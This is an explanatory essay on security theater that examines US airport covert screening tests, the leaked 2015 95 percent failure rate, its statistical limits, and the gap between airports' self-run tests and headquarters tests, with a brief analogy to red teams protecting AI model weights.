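# Security theater: what airport screening tests show, and what they imply for AI labs

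## What is security theater, and how can it be told from protection?

Security theater is a security measure that makes people feel safer while doing little to lower the risk it targets. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer who writes about security for general readers, introduced the term in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*. He wrote that one goal of a countermeasure is to make people feel secure as well as be secure, but that some "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality". He called these theater, "palliative at best". The word-history entry *Security Theater* reproduces the passage and early uses in the press. A Toronto newspaper used the term in September 2003, and by July 2007 Kip Hawley, then head of the agency that screens US air passengers, was applying it to his own agency's ban on cigarette lighters.

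That agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), is still the standard example. Schneier says he invented the term specifically to describe it, according to *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026). Congress created the TSA on November 19, 2001, ten weeks after the September 11 attacks. It screened about 17.8 million travelers in the week of Thanksgiving 2026 (Newsroom America, *TSA Screens Record 17.8 Million Thanksgiving Travelers*, 2026).

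The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, audits the TSA and runs its own tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also checks the TSA's work. Much of what these two watchdogs know comes from covert tests, in which testers pose as passengers and try to carry a gun, a simulated bomb or another threat item through a checkpoint. The failure rate is the share of tests in which nobody stopped the item, and the detection rate is the rest. According to the TSA's *Covert Testing*, such tests go back to the 1970s, when testers used rudimentary mock bombs and guns. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) explains that DHS treats the results as classified. The best-known figure, 67 failures in 70 tests in 2015, reached the public through a news report.

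Companies that train AI models face a related problem. They have to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A red team is a group assigned to attack an organization's defenses as an adversary would. Its role at an AI company is roughly that of covert testers at an airport.

### Feeling secure and being secure

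In *All Security Involves Trade-offs*, the opening chapter of *Beyond Fear*, Schneier distinguishes between feeling secure and being protected, and he bases his definition of security theater on the difference. A person can have either one, both, or neither.

| | Protected in fact | Not protected in fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Feels protected** | A homeowner with a burglar alarm that works | A tenant in an office building where a guard glances at photo IDs |
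| **Does not feel protected** | A nervous airline passenger, who would run a greater risk on the road | A cyclist who has left a bike unlocked on a street known for thefts |

Theater belongs in the top right cell. The office guard example comes from Schneier's *Beyond Security Theater* (2009). He writes that nobody has ever explained how checking that a visitor has a photo ID makes the building safer, but a uniformed guard looking at cards looks like security. He gives a starker case from the months after September 11, when the government stationed National Guard troops in US airports with no bullets in their guns.

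Schneier argues in *The Feeling and Reality of Security*, a 2008 essay on his blog, that people's feeling of security matches reality most of the time. The two differ when people have too few examples to learn from, or when strong emotion distorts how they judge the examples they have. He has also defended a little security theater for people who are more frightened than the facts warrant. In *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, Glaskowsky (2008) reports that an audience member at one of Schneier's talks saw a danger that, if the threat later grew, people would still feel reassured and would underrate a risk that had become real.

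Schneier has changed his definition of security theater. *In Praise of Security Theater*, a 2007 essay, defines it as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". By 2009 he defined it as security that makes people feel better without doing anything to improve their actual safety. The first definition depends on purpose and the second on effect, and a measure can meet one without the other. A rule meant purely to calm the public may happen to be useful, and an official may sincerely believe in a rule that does nothing. The definition based on effect is better because outsiders can test a measure's effect but can rarely establish its purpose.

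A measure's purpose still matters, because people who maintain it for an audience have little reason to check how it affects an attacker. Such measures are usually called "performative." TechTarget's *What is security theater?*, a trade-press explainer, treats "performative security" as a synonym for security theater that emphasizes intent. The two terms are better kept separate, because a performative measure may or may not protect anything.

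### Why theater arises

On January 31, 2007, Boston police mistook blinking signs advertising a television cartoon for bombs and shut down parts of the city, at a cost of more than $1 million. Schneier (2007), in *Why Smart Cops Do Dumb Things*, explained the reaction by looking at which failures get officials fired. Nobody would blame the police for failing to notice a backpack full of explosives in a crowded cinema, but there would be inquiries and calls for resignations if they ignored a strange device with lights and wires that turned out to be a bomb. Officials therefore guard against the attacks they would be blamed for missing. Schneier explained airport rules the same way. Passengers had to take off their shoes after Richard Reid tried to blow up a plane with a shoe bomb, and had to give up their liquids after the 2006 plot to use liquid explosives. Each method looked obvious in hindsight,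 and no agency wants to miss an obvious attack twice. Schneier thought the officials were responding sensibly to their incentives rather than being incompetent.

A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues that many voters see an attack as unpredictable and don't blame elected incumbents for it. It points out that neither US party suffered at the polls for failing to prevent September 11. On this account, politicians come under pressure after an attack, when voters want to see them do something. Visible measures meet that demand better than obscure ones that might work.

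Political scientists have worked out the role of visibility more carefully than the rest of the argument. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, built a formal model with three players: voters, a government and a terrorist organization. The government can spend on observable measures, each aimed at one tactic, or on general measures that voters cannot see. Terrorists can switch tactics. The government wants to be re-elected, so it spends more on observable measures than is best for society. This distortion is worst when terrorists have many tactics to choose from, which is also when defending against any single tactic is least useful. The model shows that theater-like spending can follow from ordinary electoral incentives, without stupidity or bad faith. It does not measure how much of any real budget is spent this way.

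The same choice between unnoticed prevention and visible help arises with natural disasters, where researchers have measured how voters respond. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared US government spending with election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but gave it no credit for preparedness, although the paper estimates that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 in future damage. Later work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, summarized in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, found voters more interested in preparedness than legislators assume. The findings may be compatible, because legislators who wrongly believe that prevention earns no votes will still neglect it in favor of visible measures.

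People can correct such mistakes about ordinary crime because it is common. Schneier notes that if a salesman offers a worthless burglar alarm, society finds out fairly soon from the crime figures. But if he offers a national antiterrorism system, and there were no attacks before or after it, nobody can tell whether it worked. Suppose that successful attacks on some target happen at random, on average once in twenty years, and that a new measure halves the rate. The chance of ten years without a successful attack is then about 61 percent without the measure and 78 percent with it. Such a decade is likely either way, so it hardly helps to distinguish a measure that halves the danger from one that does nothing.

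Successful security also leaves little evidence that it worked. *All Security Involves Trade-offs* points out that if the September 11 plot had failed, people might never have learned whether good security or an unrelated accident stopped it, and might never have heard of the plot. Covert tests are valuable mainly because they supply many attempts to study, while real attacks are rare.

### Defending against one imagined plot

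Fear of blame and the wish to be seen acting both push officials toward measures that address one specific attack scenario. Schneier calls an overly specific scenario, such as terrorists with crop dusters or a poisoned milk supply, a movie-plot threat. Some movie plots have happened, and those frighten people most. A defense against one of them helps only if the next attacker uses the same plan. Schneier's *Movie-Plot Threats in the Guardian* describes how attackers adapted to airport security. After the authorities banned guns and knives, attackers used box cutters. After the authorities confiscated box cutters, an attacker hid explosives in his shoes, and once they screened shoes, plotters turned to liquids. An attacker can also choose a shopping mall instead, or the crowd waiting outside the checkpoint. The US has about five million commercial buildings, too many for any government to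 guard against every kind of attack.

His alternative in *Beyond Security Theater* is to rely on intelligence, investigation and emergency response. An attack runs from planning, recruiting and funding through practice and execution to the aftermath. Intelligence and investigation address the early stages and emergency response addresses the aftermath, and none of them requires guessing the plot correctly. He cites the men behind the liquid-explosives plan, whom police in London caught through ordinary intelligence work. He argues that the police would have caught them whatever target and weapon they had chosen.

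The substitution argument is strong against narrow rules but fairly weak against screening in general. Schneier grants that airplanes deserve special protection, because a small bomb can kill everyone aboard. He credits most of the real improvement since 2001 to reinforced cockpit doors and to passengers who now know to fight back. Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation at Metropolitan State University of Denver whom Rahmanan interviewed, answers that passengers may never realize a hijacking is under way, and that future attackers may bring firearms or explosives instead of knives. A locked cockpit door does nothing about a bomb in the cabin. The substitution argument also doesn't show how well the substitute methods work. A ban that drives attackers from a reliable method to an unreliable one makes their attacks less likely to succeed, even if it doesn't stop them from trying.

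### Four questions to ask of a measure

*Beyond Fear* offers a five-step procedure for judging security. It asks what assets a person is trying to protect, what risks they face, how well the proposed solution reduces those risks, what new risks it brings, and what it costs in money, convenience and freedom. Together the steps are meant to settle whether a measure is worth having. Whether it is theater is a narrower matter that turns on how well it reduces the risk, and that step is easier to apply in smaller pieces:

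1. Which attacker and which attack does the measure address?
2. By how much does it cut that attacker's chance of success?
3. Can the attacker go around it?
4. Who has tested this, and independently of whom?

The office ID check does badly on all of them. It would stop an intruder who carries no photo ID, but few people who plan to enter a building under false pretenses would leave theirs at home. It barely reduces anyone else's chance of success. An intruder who wants to avoid the desk can follow an employee through a side door, a trick that TechTarget mentions. And if the landlord has never sent a stranger to try to get past the check, the claim that it works is based only on how it looks.

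Whether an attacker can go around a measure is a separate question, because a way around it can cancel a real improvement. Suppose an intruder has an 80 percent chance of getting past the front desk and a 60 percent chance of getting in through the loading dock. New equipment cuts the front-desk figure to 10 percent. A test at the front desk will show a large improvement, but an intruder who knows the building will use the dock, so his chance of getting in has fallen only from 80 percent to 60. A less informed intruder will still try the front desk and will usually be caught. The value of the equipment therefore depends on which attacker the owner has in mind, and an answer that doesn't specify the attacker is hard to interpret.

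TechTarget treats it as a warning sign when nobody can measure a control's effect and there is no qualitative evidence of one either. It recommends simulated attacks to test whether the control works. The tester's independence matters because the people who run a measure will be blamed if it fails, and a tester who reports to them shares their interest in a good score.

Cost is not one of the four. A measure can protect people and still cost more than the protection is worth, and calling it theater confuses the complaint that it is too expensive with the complaint that it doesn't protect anyone.

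### What people mistake for theater

A sound measure carried out badly can produce the same embarrassing headlines as theater, so the useful test is whether the measure would stop anyone if it were done perfectly. An X-ray machine can show a gun in a bag. If the officer at the screen misses the gun, the cause may be poor training, fatigue or a confusing procedure, and fixing it would restore the protection. The office ID check can't be fixed this way, because a guard who inspects every card flawlessly still admits any intruder who has a driver's license. A failure rate alone can't distinguish theater from bad execution, because it gives the share of mock items that got through, not the reason they did. The distinction also blurs with time. TechTarget lists unconnected security cameras as a classic example of theater, though the cameras themselves may work well. A camera left unconnected by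 mistake is bad execution, but it becomes theater if the owner finds out and leaves it up for appearance.

Other measures work, but against a threat so small that they seem pointless. Many hospitals fit newborns with an electronic ankle bracelet that sets off an alarm if someone takes the baby out of the maternity ward. *In Praise of Security Theater* counted about 233 infant abductions in the US over 22 years. With some four million births a year, that is a risk of one in 375,000 for each child, against an infant mortality rate of one in 145. Schneier called the bracelets theater because he thought they served mainly to reassure mothers. By his later definition, they are theater only if the alarm does not work. If it does, they lower a real but tiny risk, and the sensible objection is that the money might save more babies elsewhere. Two parents who commented under the essay complained that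 the tags kept slipping off, in one case for long periods without any alarm. These are anecdotes, but unlike the abduction statistics, they are direct evidence about whether the bracelets protect anyone.

Visible deterrents are the hardest measures to tell from theater, because both depend on being seen. *Beyond Fear* acknowledges that theater "scares off stupid attackers", in a passage that TechTarget quotes. Theater influences the people being protected, while deterrence influences attackers. The soldiers with empty rifles may have done both for a while, at least with attackers who did not know the rifles were unloaded.

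The usual tests also fail to measure deterrence. Deterrence reduces the number of attempts, but a covert test measures only what happens once an attempt is made. Price offers the best-known evidence from airports. Hijackings of US carriers fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, after the federal government introduced universal screening of passengers and bags in January 1973. Rahmanan adds that screening was not the only cause. This comparison was possible only because hijackings were so frequent then. Where attacks are rare, there is usually nothing to count, so it is hard to prove that a good measure deters attacks and equally hard to refute the same claim about a useless one.

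## What did the 2015 airport tests find, and how far can the 95 percent figure be trusted?

On June 1, 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) attributed the count to unnamed officials briefed on a classified report by the DHS inspector general. The officials would not say when the tests took place, only that they had ended recently. Federal Times' *DHS watchdog smuggled fake bombs past TSA screeners* (2015) gave the same count a day later, also from unnamed officials. But it credited ABC with reporting the details first, so it may not be an independent source.

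### The official response

DHS leaders already knew the results were bad. According to John Roth, the inspector general at the time, Secretary of Homeland Security Jeh Johnson summoned the TSA's senior leaders within 24 hours of hearing the preliminary results. On the evening of the ABC story, Johnson reassigned the TSA's acting head, Melvin Carraway, to a DHS office that deals with state and local police.

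Johnson also published six orders, which TheBlaze's *Homeland Security Secretary Responds Forcefully* (2015) reproduces. He told the TSA to rewrite its screening procedures to address the weaknesses the testers had found, brief the security director at every US airport, retrain all its officers, and retest its screening equipment. He asked for more covert tests and appointed a team of senior officials to report to him every two weeks. He did not confirm the failure rate. GBH's *Head of TSA Reassigned After Tests Reveal Security Failures* (2015) reports that he called the results classified and said the department took them "very seriously."

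The American Federation of Government Employees, the screeners' union, warned against a rush to judgment while so little of the report was public. It pointed to understaffing and "unrealistic line-speed standards." The union had an obvious reason to blame management, but Peter Neffenger, a Coast Guard vice admiral who took over the TSA that summer, later conceded part of its point. In his testimony on November 3, 2015, transcribed in House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *TSA* (2017), he described "significant pressure to quickly clear passengers", even when officers had not fully resolved an alarm. He added that officers had not understood what their equipment could do, and that several procedures for resolving alarms were inadequate.

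The TSA put every front-line officer through new training in August and September 2015. It also listed 22 major corrective actions it had taken or planned. In June 2016, Roth told the Senate that 21 of the 22 were still open, though he was satisfied with the agency's response so far (*Frustrated Travelers*, 2016).

### Two accounts of the same tests

Roth's office finished its report in September 2015, more than three months after the leak, but both covered the same round of tests. Some readers took the report for a second failure. After the November hearing, Kasperowicz (2015), in *Watchdog slams TSA*, wrote that the agency had "once again failed a round of secret tests". But on June 9, eight days after the ABC story, Roth (2015), in *Oversight of the Transportation Security Administration*, had told senators that his auditors had recently completed the fieldwork and would issue their final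 report in late summer or early fall. At an October hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Reform and Improvement* (2016), Representative Kathleen Rice also said that someone had leaked the results before the report was complete.

Roth described the tests in public as far as the classification rules allowed, most fully in his written statement for the November hearing, Roth (2015), in *TSA*. The statement differs from the ABC story on two points.

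| | Fishel and colleagues | Roth |
|---|---|---|
| **Airports** | "Dozens" of the nation's busiest | Eight, of different sizes |
| **Testers** | Homeland Security "Red Teams" | Auditors "without any special knowledge or training" |
| **Result** | 67 failures in 70 tests | "Disappointing and troubling", and consistent at every airport |
| **Basis** | Unnamed officials who had received a briefing | Testimony by the head of the office that ran the tests |

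Roth is the better source on how the tests worked. His staff ran them, he testified under oath, and some members of Congress in his audience had the classified report and could have contradicted him. The claim that "dozens" of the busiest airports were tested is also implausible. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) counted only 27 US airports in the top size category, so dozens would have meant nearly all of them.

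The testers' identity matters more than the number of airports they visited, because the TSA's defenders had long argued that expert testers make the tests unfair. In 2013 John Pistole, then head of the TSA, told a House hearing that red team members were "super terrorists" who knew the screening rules exactly and could do things that not even the best terrorists could. Fishel and colleagues repeated the remark in their story on the 2015 tests, but Pistole had been talking about the TSA's own red team two years earlier. If Roth's description is right, the excuse does not apply to his auditors.

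It may apply a little, because Roth's phrase describes only the people who walked through the checkpoints, and an untrained person can carry out a plan drawn up by experienced colleagues. His office had completed eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004, including one on an earlier generation of body scanners, and it writes its own test protocols. The auditors were probably easier to catch than Pistole's team but harder to catch than a newcomer working alone.

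Roth and Neffenger also disagreed in public about what the tests covered. Neffenger told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that the tests concerned one part of the system, the body scanners, and that the system as a whole remained effective. Roth wrote that they tested the whole checkpoint in real-world conditions, and that denying that they reflected "the totality of aviation security" would be misleading.

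According to its official summary, the DHS Office of Inspector General's audit, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), set out to judge the body scanners, the software that marks suspicious spots on an outline of the passenger's body, and the officers who follow up. As Roth insisted, it tested more than a machine. But it did not test all aviation security, since a trial that ends just past the checkpoint cannot measure cockpit doors or air marshals. The stated objective also does not mention the X-ray screening of carry-on bags, so the result may be weak evidence about bag screening.

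### Is the count itself right?

No document released by DHS or Congress confirms the rate. The official summary omits even the number of tests and the names of the airports. The evidence for the figure of 67 out of 70 is therefore what unnamed officials told ABC and how other people acted after the story appeared.

Officials' behavior suggests that the figure is at least close. Neffenger treated the leak as genuine when he testified that the inspector general's findings "were, unfortunately, leaked to the media." Senators John Thune and Bill Nelson, who led the committee that oversees the TSA, repeated the count without qualification in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Joint Thune and Nelson Statement on TSA Checkpoint Test Failure* (2015). Both had spoken with Johnson the night before, though they were still asking for briefings. By October the House subcommittee had the classified report,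 and its members kept using the figure while attributing it to the press. Rice called it "reported", and the chairman, John Katko, said "allegedly." They could not have confirmed a classified number, but they had good reason to stop using it if they knew it was badly wrong.

The exact count is less certain. The officials ABC cited had seen preliminary findings, and Roth later spoke of "validated test results", which implies that his office checked the results after the fieldwork. If it discarded or rescored a few tests, the final figure would differ slightly from 67 in 70. It is still reasonable to believe that the auditors nearly always got through.

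### What 70 tests can establish

Sixty-seven failures in 70 tests is a rate of 95.7 percent, which ABC reported as 95 percent and members of Congress rounded to 96. Seventy tests are a small sample, and another 70 under the same conditions would probably have given a somewhat different result. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of such a study.

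The textbook formula for a proportion *p* from *n* tests is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it gives a range from 91.0 to 100.5 percent, which includes impossible failure rates because the formula works badly when a proportion is close to 0 or 1. Wilson's method, a standard correction, gives 88.1 to 98.5 percent. If screeners missed 88 percent of such items, they would catch three or fewer out of 70 only about one time in 40. Luck alone is a poor explanation for the result, since even the lowest failure rate in the range is very high.

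That calculation assumes that the tests were independent, meaning that the outcome of one couldn't help predict the outcome of the next. They probably weren't. The auditors ran 70 tests at eight airports, an average of almost nine per airport. Tests at one airport share managers, training and machines, and perhaps the same shift of officers. If one airport is unusually lax, nine failures there partly reflect that shared laxness, so they are weaker evidence about other airports than nine failures at nine different airports would be.

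Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tests per airport and *ρ* measures how alike the results at one airport are. The value of *ρ* is 0 if results at the same airport are no more alike than results at different airports, and 1 if every test at an airport has the same result, in which case 70 tests provide only as much information as eight independent ones. Nobody outside the government knows the real value, but assuming equal numbers of tests at each airport makes it easy to calculate the effect of a few plausible ones.

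| Likeness within an airport (*ρ*) | The 70 tests are worth | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 independent tests | 88 to 98.5 percent |
| 0.1 | 39 | 84 to 99 percent |
| 0.3 | 21 | 78 to 99 percent |

Roth said the results were consistent across every airport, which supports the lower values. This fits the arithmetic, since the three catches came from at most three airports and at least five of the eight therefore caught nobody.

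Consistency between airports has another possible explanation, which also weakens the figure. All US checkpoints follow the same TSA procedures, and many use the same machines. If the auditors found one method that beats the equipment and used it everywhere, they would get through everywhere, and the 70 tests would be repeated measurements of a few weaknesses. Roth testified that his auditors varied their methods, but the public record doesn't show how many they used or how often they used each.

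### How the choice of items sets the rate

Suppose screeners catch 90 percent of guns that travelers have left in their bags and 5 percent of well-hidden mock bombs. A test team that uses only guns will report a failure rate of 10 percent. A team that uses only mock bombs will report 95 percent, and a team that uses equal numbers of each will report 52.5 percent. All three figures are correct for the same officers on the same day, and they differ only because the teams used different test items.

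Covert testers cannot sample at random, as pollsters do from a known population of voters, because there are too few real attackers to show what a typical attack looks like. They have to choose items by judgment, so their results can prove that a weakness exists but cannot show how screeners perform in general. GAO called the TSA's own national tests a "snapshot" of how well screening worked and said that, without probability sampling, they were not a measure of performance. Nobody has published how Roth's office chose its eight airports or its items, so the same caution applies to the 2015 rate.

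TSA officials understood well before 2015 that harder tests lower pass rates. When they redesigned the tests that airports run on themselves, they planned performance measures for the easier tests but not for the hardest ones, on which they expected low pass rates.

A hard test is still useful for finding holes before an attacker does. To find them, testers should look for the methods most likely to work, and a high failure rate means they found some. But because testers chose those methods, the rate is a poor estimate of how often screening fails on average. Critics of the TSA often treat the 2015 result as an average, and its defenders sometimes respond as though a hard test proved nothing.

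### What a failure rate measures

A covert test is scored only as a pass or a failure, even though the checkpoint has several steps. In one of the 2015 tests, according to Fishel and colleagues, the tester set off an alarm and an officer stopped him, but the officer who then searched him did not find the mock bomb. The test counts as a failure, although the alarm worked.

If screeners must first get an alarm and then find the item, the detection rate is the product of the success rates of the two steps. Suppose that a scanner flags 60 percent of mock bombs and officers find only 10 percent of those it flags. They would detect 6 percent and miss 94 percent. A better scanner that flagged 90 percent would raise detection only to 9 percent, while officers who found 80 percent of flagged items would raise it to 48 percent with the old scanner. You can't tell from the 94 percent failure rate alone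 which step to improve.

Jennifer Grover, a director at GAO, told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that the TSA had tested the effectiveness of its body scanners in the laboratory without examining how officers used them in airports. She said the whole process becomes less effective if officers don't search properly after an alarm. Her account fits the causes Neffenger listed, which included rushed officers and unresolved alarms.

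The cause of the failures also bears on whether the checkpoint was theater or a sound measure carried out badly. Schneier didn't know which it was, and in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (2015) he asked whether the fault lay in the procedures, the training, the technology or PreCheck, the TSA's program of lighter screening for travelers it considers low-risk. Roth later blamed technology, procedures and human error, and said his auditors had also found "layers of security simply missing". He did not say publicly how much each contributed. The 2015 tests therefore show that the checkpoint was failing to do its job, but not whether it could have done it.

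The 95 percent figure comes from tests with hidden items, so it also doesn't measure the share of all weapons that get through. A reader of Schneier's post noticed that the TSA had reported finding 45 guns in the last week of May 2015. He calculated that if officers catch only 5 percent, travelers must have carried 900 guns to checkpoints that week, or 46,800 a year. Another reader pointed out that most people caught with guns have forgotten they are carrying them and haven't tried to hide them, so screeners probably catch far more than 5 percent of those guns.

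The 95 percent figure is also not a terrorist's chance of success, because the checkpoint is only one of several stages. Suppose the police break up half of all bomb plots before anyone reaches an airport, 95 percent of the remaining bombers get through the checkpoint, and half of their bombs work. A plot's chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 24 percent. The two figures of one half are invented, but plots have failed at both stages. Roth's statement mentions the bombs hidden in printer cartridges in 2010, which intelligence uncovered, and Richard Reid, whom passengers and crew overpowered.

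Roth concluded from the history that there is no easy substitute for the checkpoint, which counts against Schneier's preference for intelligence over checkpoints. He wrote that 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers were unknown to the intelligence agencies, and that the plotters had recruited many of them for that reason. The FBI had also looked at one of the Boston Marathon bombers two years before the attack and judged that he posed no terrorist threat. These examples show that the earlier stages of security also miss attackers, but not how much the checkpoint adds. Judging by his own office's 2015 results, the checkpoint added little against a prepared tester.

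Real attackers also differ from auditors in ways that could make them easier or harder to catch. A bomber risks prison, unlike an auditor, and may act nervously or give up. But a patient attacker can pick the weakest airport and study its checkpoint for months. Nobody knows how these differences balance out, so even a perfectly measured failure rate for auditors would be only a rough guide to the risk from terrorists.

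### Earlier and later tests

Before 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran covert tests with its own red team. A former FAA special agent argues in CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient at the expense of safety?* (2026) that the September 11 attacks should never have happened, because the government already knew of the vulnerabilities. When the TSA began testing in September 2002, it based its tests on the FAA's protocols, but GAO reports that the TSA updated the items and made the tests harder. The detection rate could therefore have fallen after 2002 even if the screeners had not got worse.

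The inspector general's later tests are just as hard to compare. The list below gives the dates of the reports.

| Report | What the auditors tested | Public failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | An earlier generation of body scanners | None |
| January 2012 | Controls on access to secure areas of airports | None |
| September 2014 | Checked baggage screening | None |
| September 2015 | Body scanners, their software and checkpoint officers | 95.7 percent, from a leak |
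| September 2017 | Checkpoint equipment, officers and procedures | Between 70 and about 80 percent, from leaks |
| August 2022 | Checked baggage screening | None |

The reports cover different tasks, such as getting a bag past a baggage scanner and walking through a staff door. The 2011 and 2015 audits both concerned body scanners, but the machines had changed, and Roth called the earlier testing "far broader." The only results he compared over time in public were from two audits of checked baggage screening. His office found no improvement between 2009 and 2014, although the TSA had spent more than $550 million on that screening. The most recent baggage tests, by DHS Office of Inspector General (2022), again found weaknesses in the officers' work, the procedures and the equipment, and the results are again classified.

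Only the 2015 and 2017 audits are similar enough that someone might read a trend into them. The official summary of the 2017 audit, DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), makes eight recommendations but gives no failure rate. CBS News reported a rate of more than 70 percent. In ABC's *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017), a source said that screening had failed more than half the time. When the reporters asked whether the rate was 80 percent, which was their own guess, the source did not correct them and replied, "You are in the ballpark."

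The same source said the result was an improvement on 2015. That may be true, since the TSA had retrained its officers and changed its procedures. But the number of tests in the 2017 report is secret, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is chance. If there were 70 again, with 56 failures, and all the tests were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. If the tests within each airport were as alike as in the last row of the earlier table, it would arise more than one time in ten. The auditors may also have changed their methods. In June 2016 Roth told the Senate that his office was developing protocols for new tests that summer, and nobody has said publicly whether those protocols matched the 2015 ones.

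Other leaked figures are no easier to compare. At the November 2015 hearing, Representative John Mica compared the 95 percent rate with a 75 percent rate that USA Today had reported from a leak in 2007. He noted that the TSA had since grown from 30,000 screeners to 46,000, and he proposed that the agency no longer do the screening. His comparison is valid only if both sets of tests used similar items at similar airports, and he offered no evidence that they did.

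The scoring can differ as well. GAO found that when inspectors from TSA headquarters decide that faulty equipment caused a miss, they call the test invalid and leave it out. Roth included technology failures in his results. Suppose a team runs 20 tests in which the equipment misses 12 items and officers miss five and catch three. Counting every miss gives a failure rate of 85 percent. Leaving out the 12 equipment failures gives five misses in eight tests, or 62.5 percent.

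The results the public sees are also biased, because a rate becomes known only when someone with access passes it on, and shocking figures make better stories. The inspector general's rates for 2011, 2012 and 2014 are still secret. Roth called all of that earlier work disappointing, but he could not say whether any of it was as bad as 67 out of 70.

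## Why did airports score better on tests they ran themselves, and were the faults fixed?

The TSA tests its own checkpoints thousands of times a year, but for years most of the testers were staff testing their own airport, and screeners did better on those tests than when outsiders ran the same ones. Without that problem, testing on this scale ought to be a better guide to how screeners do on an ordinary day than the inspector general's audits, which are small and come years apart.

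The TSA's Security Operations office started the local tests in 2007. GAO reported in a 2016 audit that there were roughly 6,500 a year, mostly at the middle of three difficulty levels. The testers were supposed to be people the officers did not know, and they tested both checkpoints and checked-baggage screening. Each airport's federal security director, the TSA's senior official there, oversaw both the screening and the tests.

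### The same tests with different testers

TSA officials became suspicious because some airports had high detection rates compared with others on the same tests. In fiscal year 2015, they hired a contractor to repeat the local tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse when the contractor tested them, so the TSA concluded that the local scores had probably overstated their performance. GAO therefore treated the program's detection rates as unreliable.

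Outsiders can treat this as a natural experiment, because the airports and the type of test stayed the same while the testers changed. The contractor's tests came after the local ones, so a decline in screening between the two would also produce the gap. But the TSA retrained its officers shortly before the contractor finished its first round, which, if anything, should have raised the later scores.

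The TSA kept the contractor on for six more months, and the gap shrank. Officials credited better communication with the airports' directors. GAO does not say which scores changed. If the local scores fell, that would suggest the local tests had become more realistic. If the contractor's scores rose, officers may have become better at screening or begun to recognize the contractor's people.

In 2016 Security Operations replaced the program with one that checked local results against headquarters results. Local testers still ran most of the tests, but headquarters testers traveled to airports every quarter to run some of the same scenarios. Managers expected the two national detection rates to differ by no more than a set number of percentage points, which the TSA keeps secret. They took a wider gap as a sign of bad local tests.

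For its 2019 audit, GAO calculated detection rates from about 12,000 tests in fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 in the first half of fiscal year 2018. It separated the results by half-year and by whether the tester hid the item on their body, in a carry-on bag or in a checked bag. In all three half-years, headquarters testers recorded lower detection rates at the checkpoint than local testers did, and the gap exceeded the TSA's own limit. The two groups' results for checked bags stayed within that limit each time. DHS classifies the rates, so the public cannot tell how large the checkpoint gap was.

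Unlike the contractor, GAO counted local results from every airport, even though headquarters testers generally skip the smallest ones. If small airports screen better, part of the gap comes from the mix of airports. They may screen better, since they scored higher than larger airports between 2012 and 2014, when the TSA sent undercover evaluators to check whether officers followed procedures and treated passengers properly. But size is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The contractor also found a gap when it compared both kinds of test at the same 40 airports, and Security Operations, which compares only airports that receive both kinds, did not dispute GAO's finding. Its officials said only that the differences had generally narrowed by early 2018.

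The headquarters rate may also be too high. The headquarters testers are about 30 screening officers and supervisors from airports around the country, and the TSA notifies an airport's director before they begin. An officer who recognizes a tester, or hears that the team has arrived, will be more alert than usual.

### How the tests lost their surprise

GAO's staff watched 19 headquarters tests at three airports and three local tests at a fourth. Officers passed all three local tests but failed "numerous" headquarters tests, according to GAO. Three tests are too few to prove much, but they showed how officers could recognize a local test. The official in charge of testing was at the checkpoint, which airport staff said was routine. At a different airport, an officer said that screeners often knew a test was under way because the testers hid the items in the same bag every time.

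Even an airport that wants a fair test may struggle to find testers its screeners don't know. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted for the 2016 audit reported this problem. One airport relied on state and local government employees and customs staff. A smaller airport used new hires, members of the National Guard and FBI personnel.

Micah Zenko, then a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (a US research organization), suggests in *How Not to Red Team* that such testers may look or act like government employees rather than travelers. He adds that testers who feel a professional bond with the screeners may want them to succeed, even unconsciously, and that some may tip them off. He says tip-offs happen far too often in security testing generally, but gives no figures. What GAO saw and heard at airports shows that officers could recognize a test, but not that anyone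 warned them on purpose.

An airport's score can be far too high even if officers recognize only a modest share of the tests. Let *d* be the share of items that officers catch when they suspect nothing, *a* the share they catch when they know about the test, and *r* the share of tests they recognize. The measured detection rate is then *d* + *r*(*a* − *d*). If officers catch 30 percent of items normally and 90 percent when alerted, and they recognize half the tests, the airport will report 60 percent, twice the real figure.

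The two scores can also be used to estimate the minimum share of local tests that officers recognized, *r*. Since alerted officers can catch at most every item, *r* must be at least (local rate − headquarters rate) ÷ (1 − headquarters rate). With a local rate of 60 percent and a headquarters rate of 30 percent, officers must have recognized at least 43 percent of the local tests. This assumes that the headquarters tests were a complete surprise and that both sets of tests used equally difficult items.

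The second assumption is doubtful. About 80 local teams built their own test items, using TSA instructions and a kit with some of the parts, such as imitation explosive. They had to find the other parts themselves. TSA officials acknowledged that how a team builds a mock bomb or packs a bag can make the item easier or harder to find. This variation makes airports hard to compare, but it raises the national average only if most teams tend to make items easy to find, and GAO did not show that they do. Recognition better explains the gap because it almost always raises scores.

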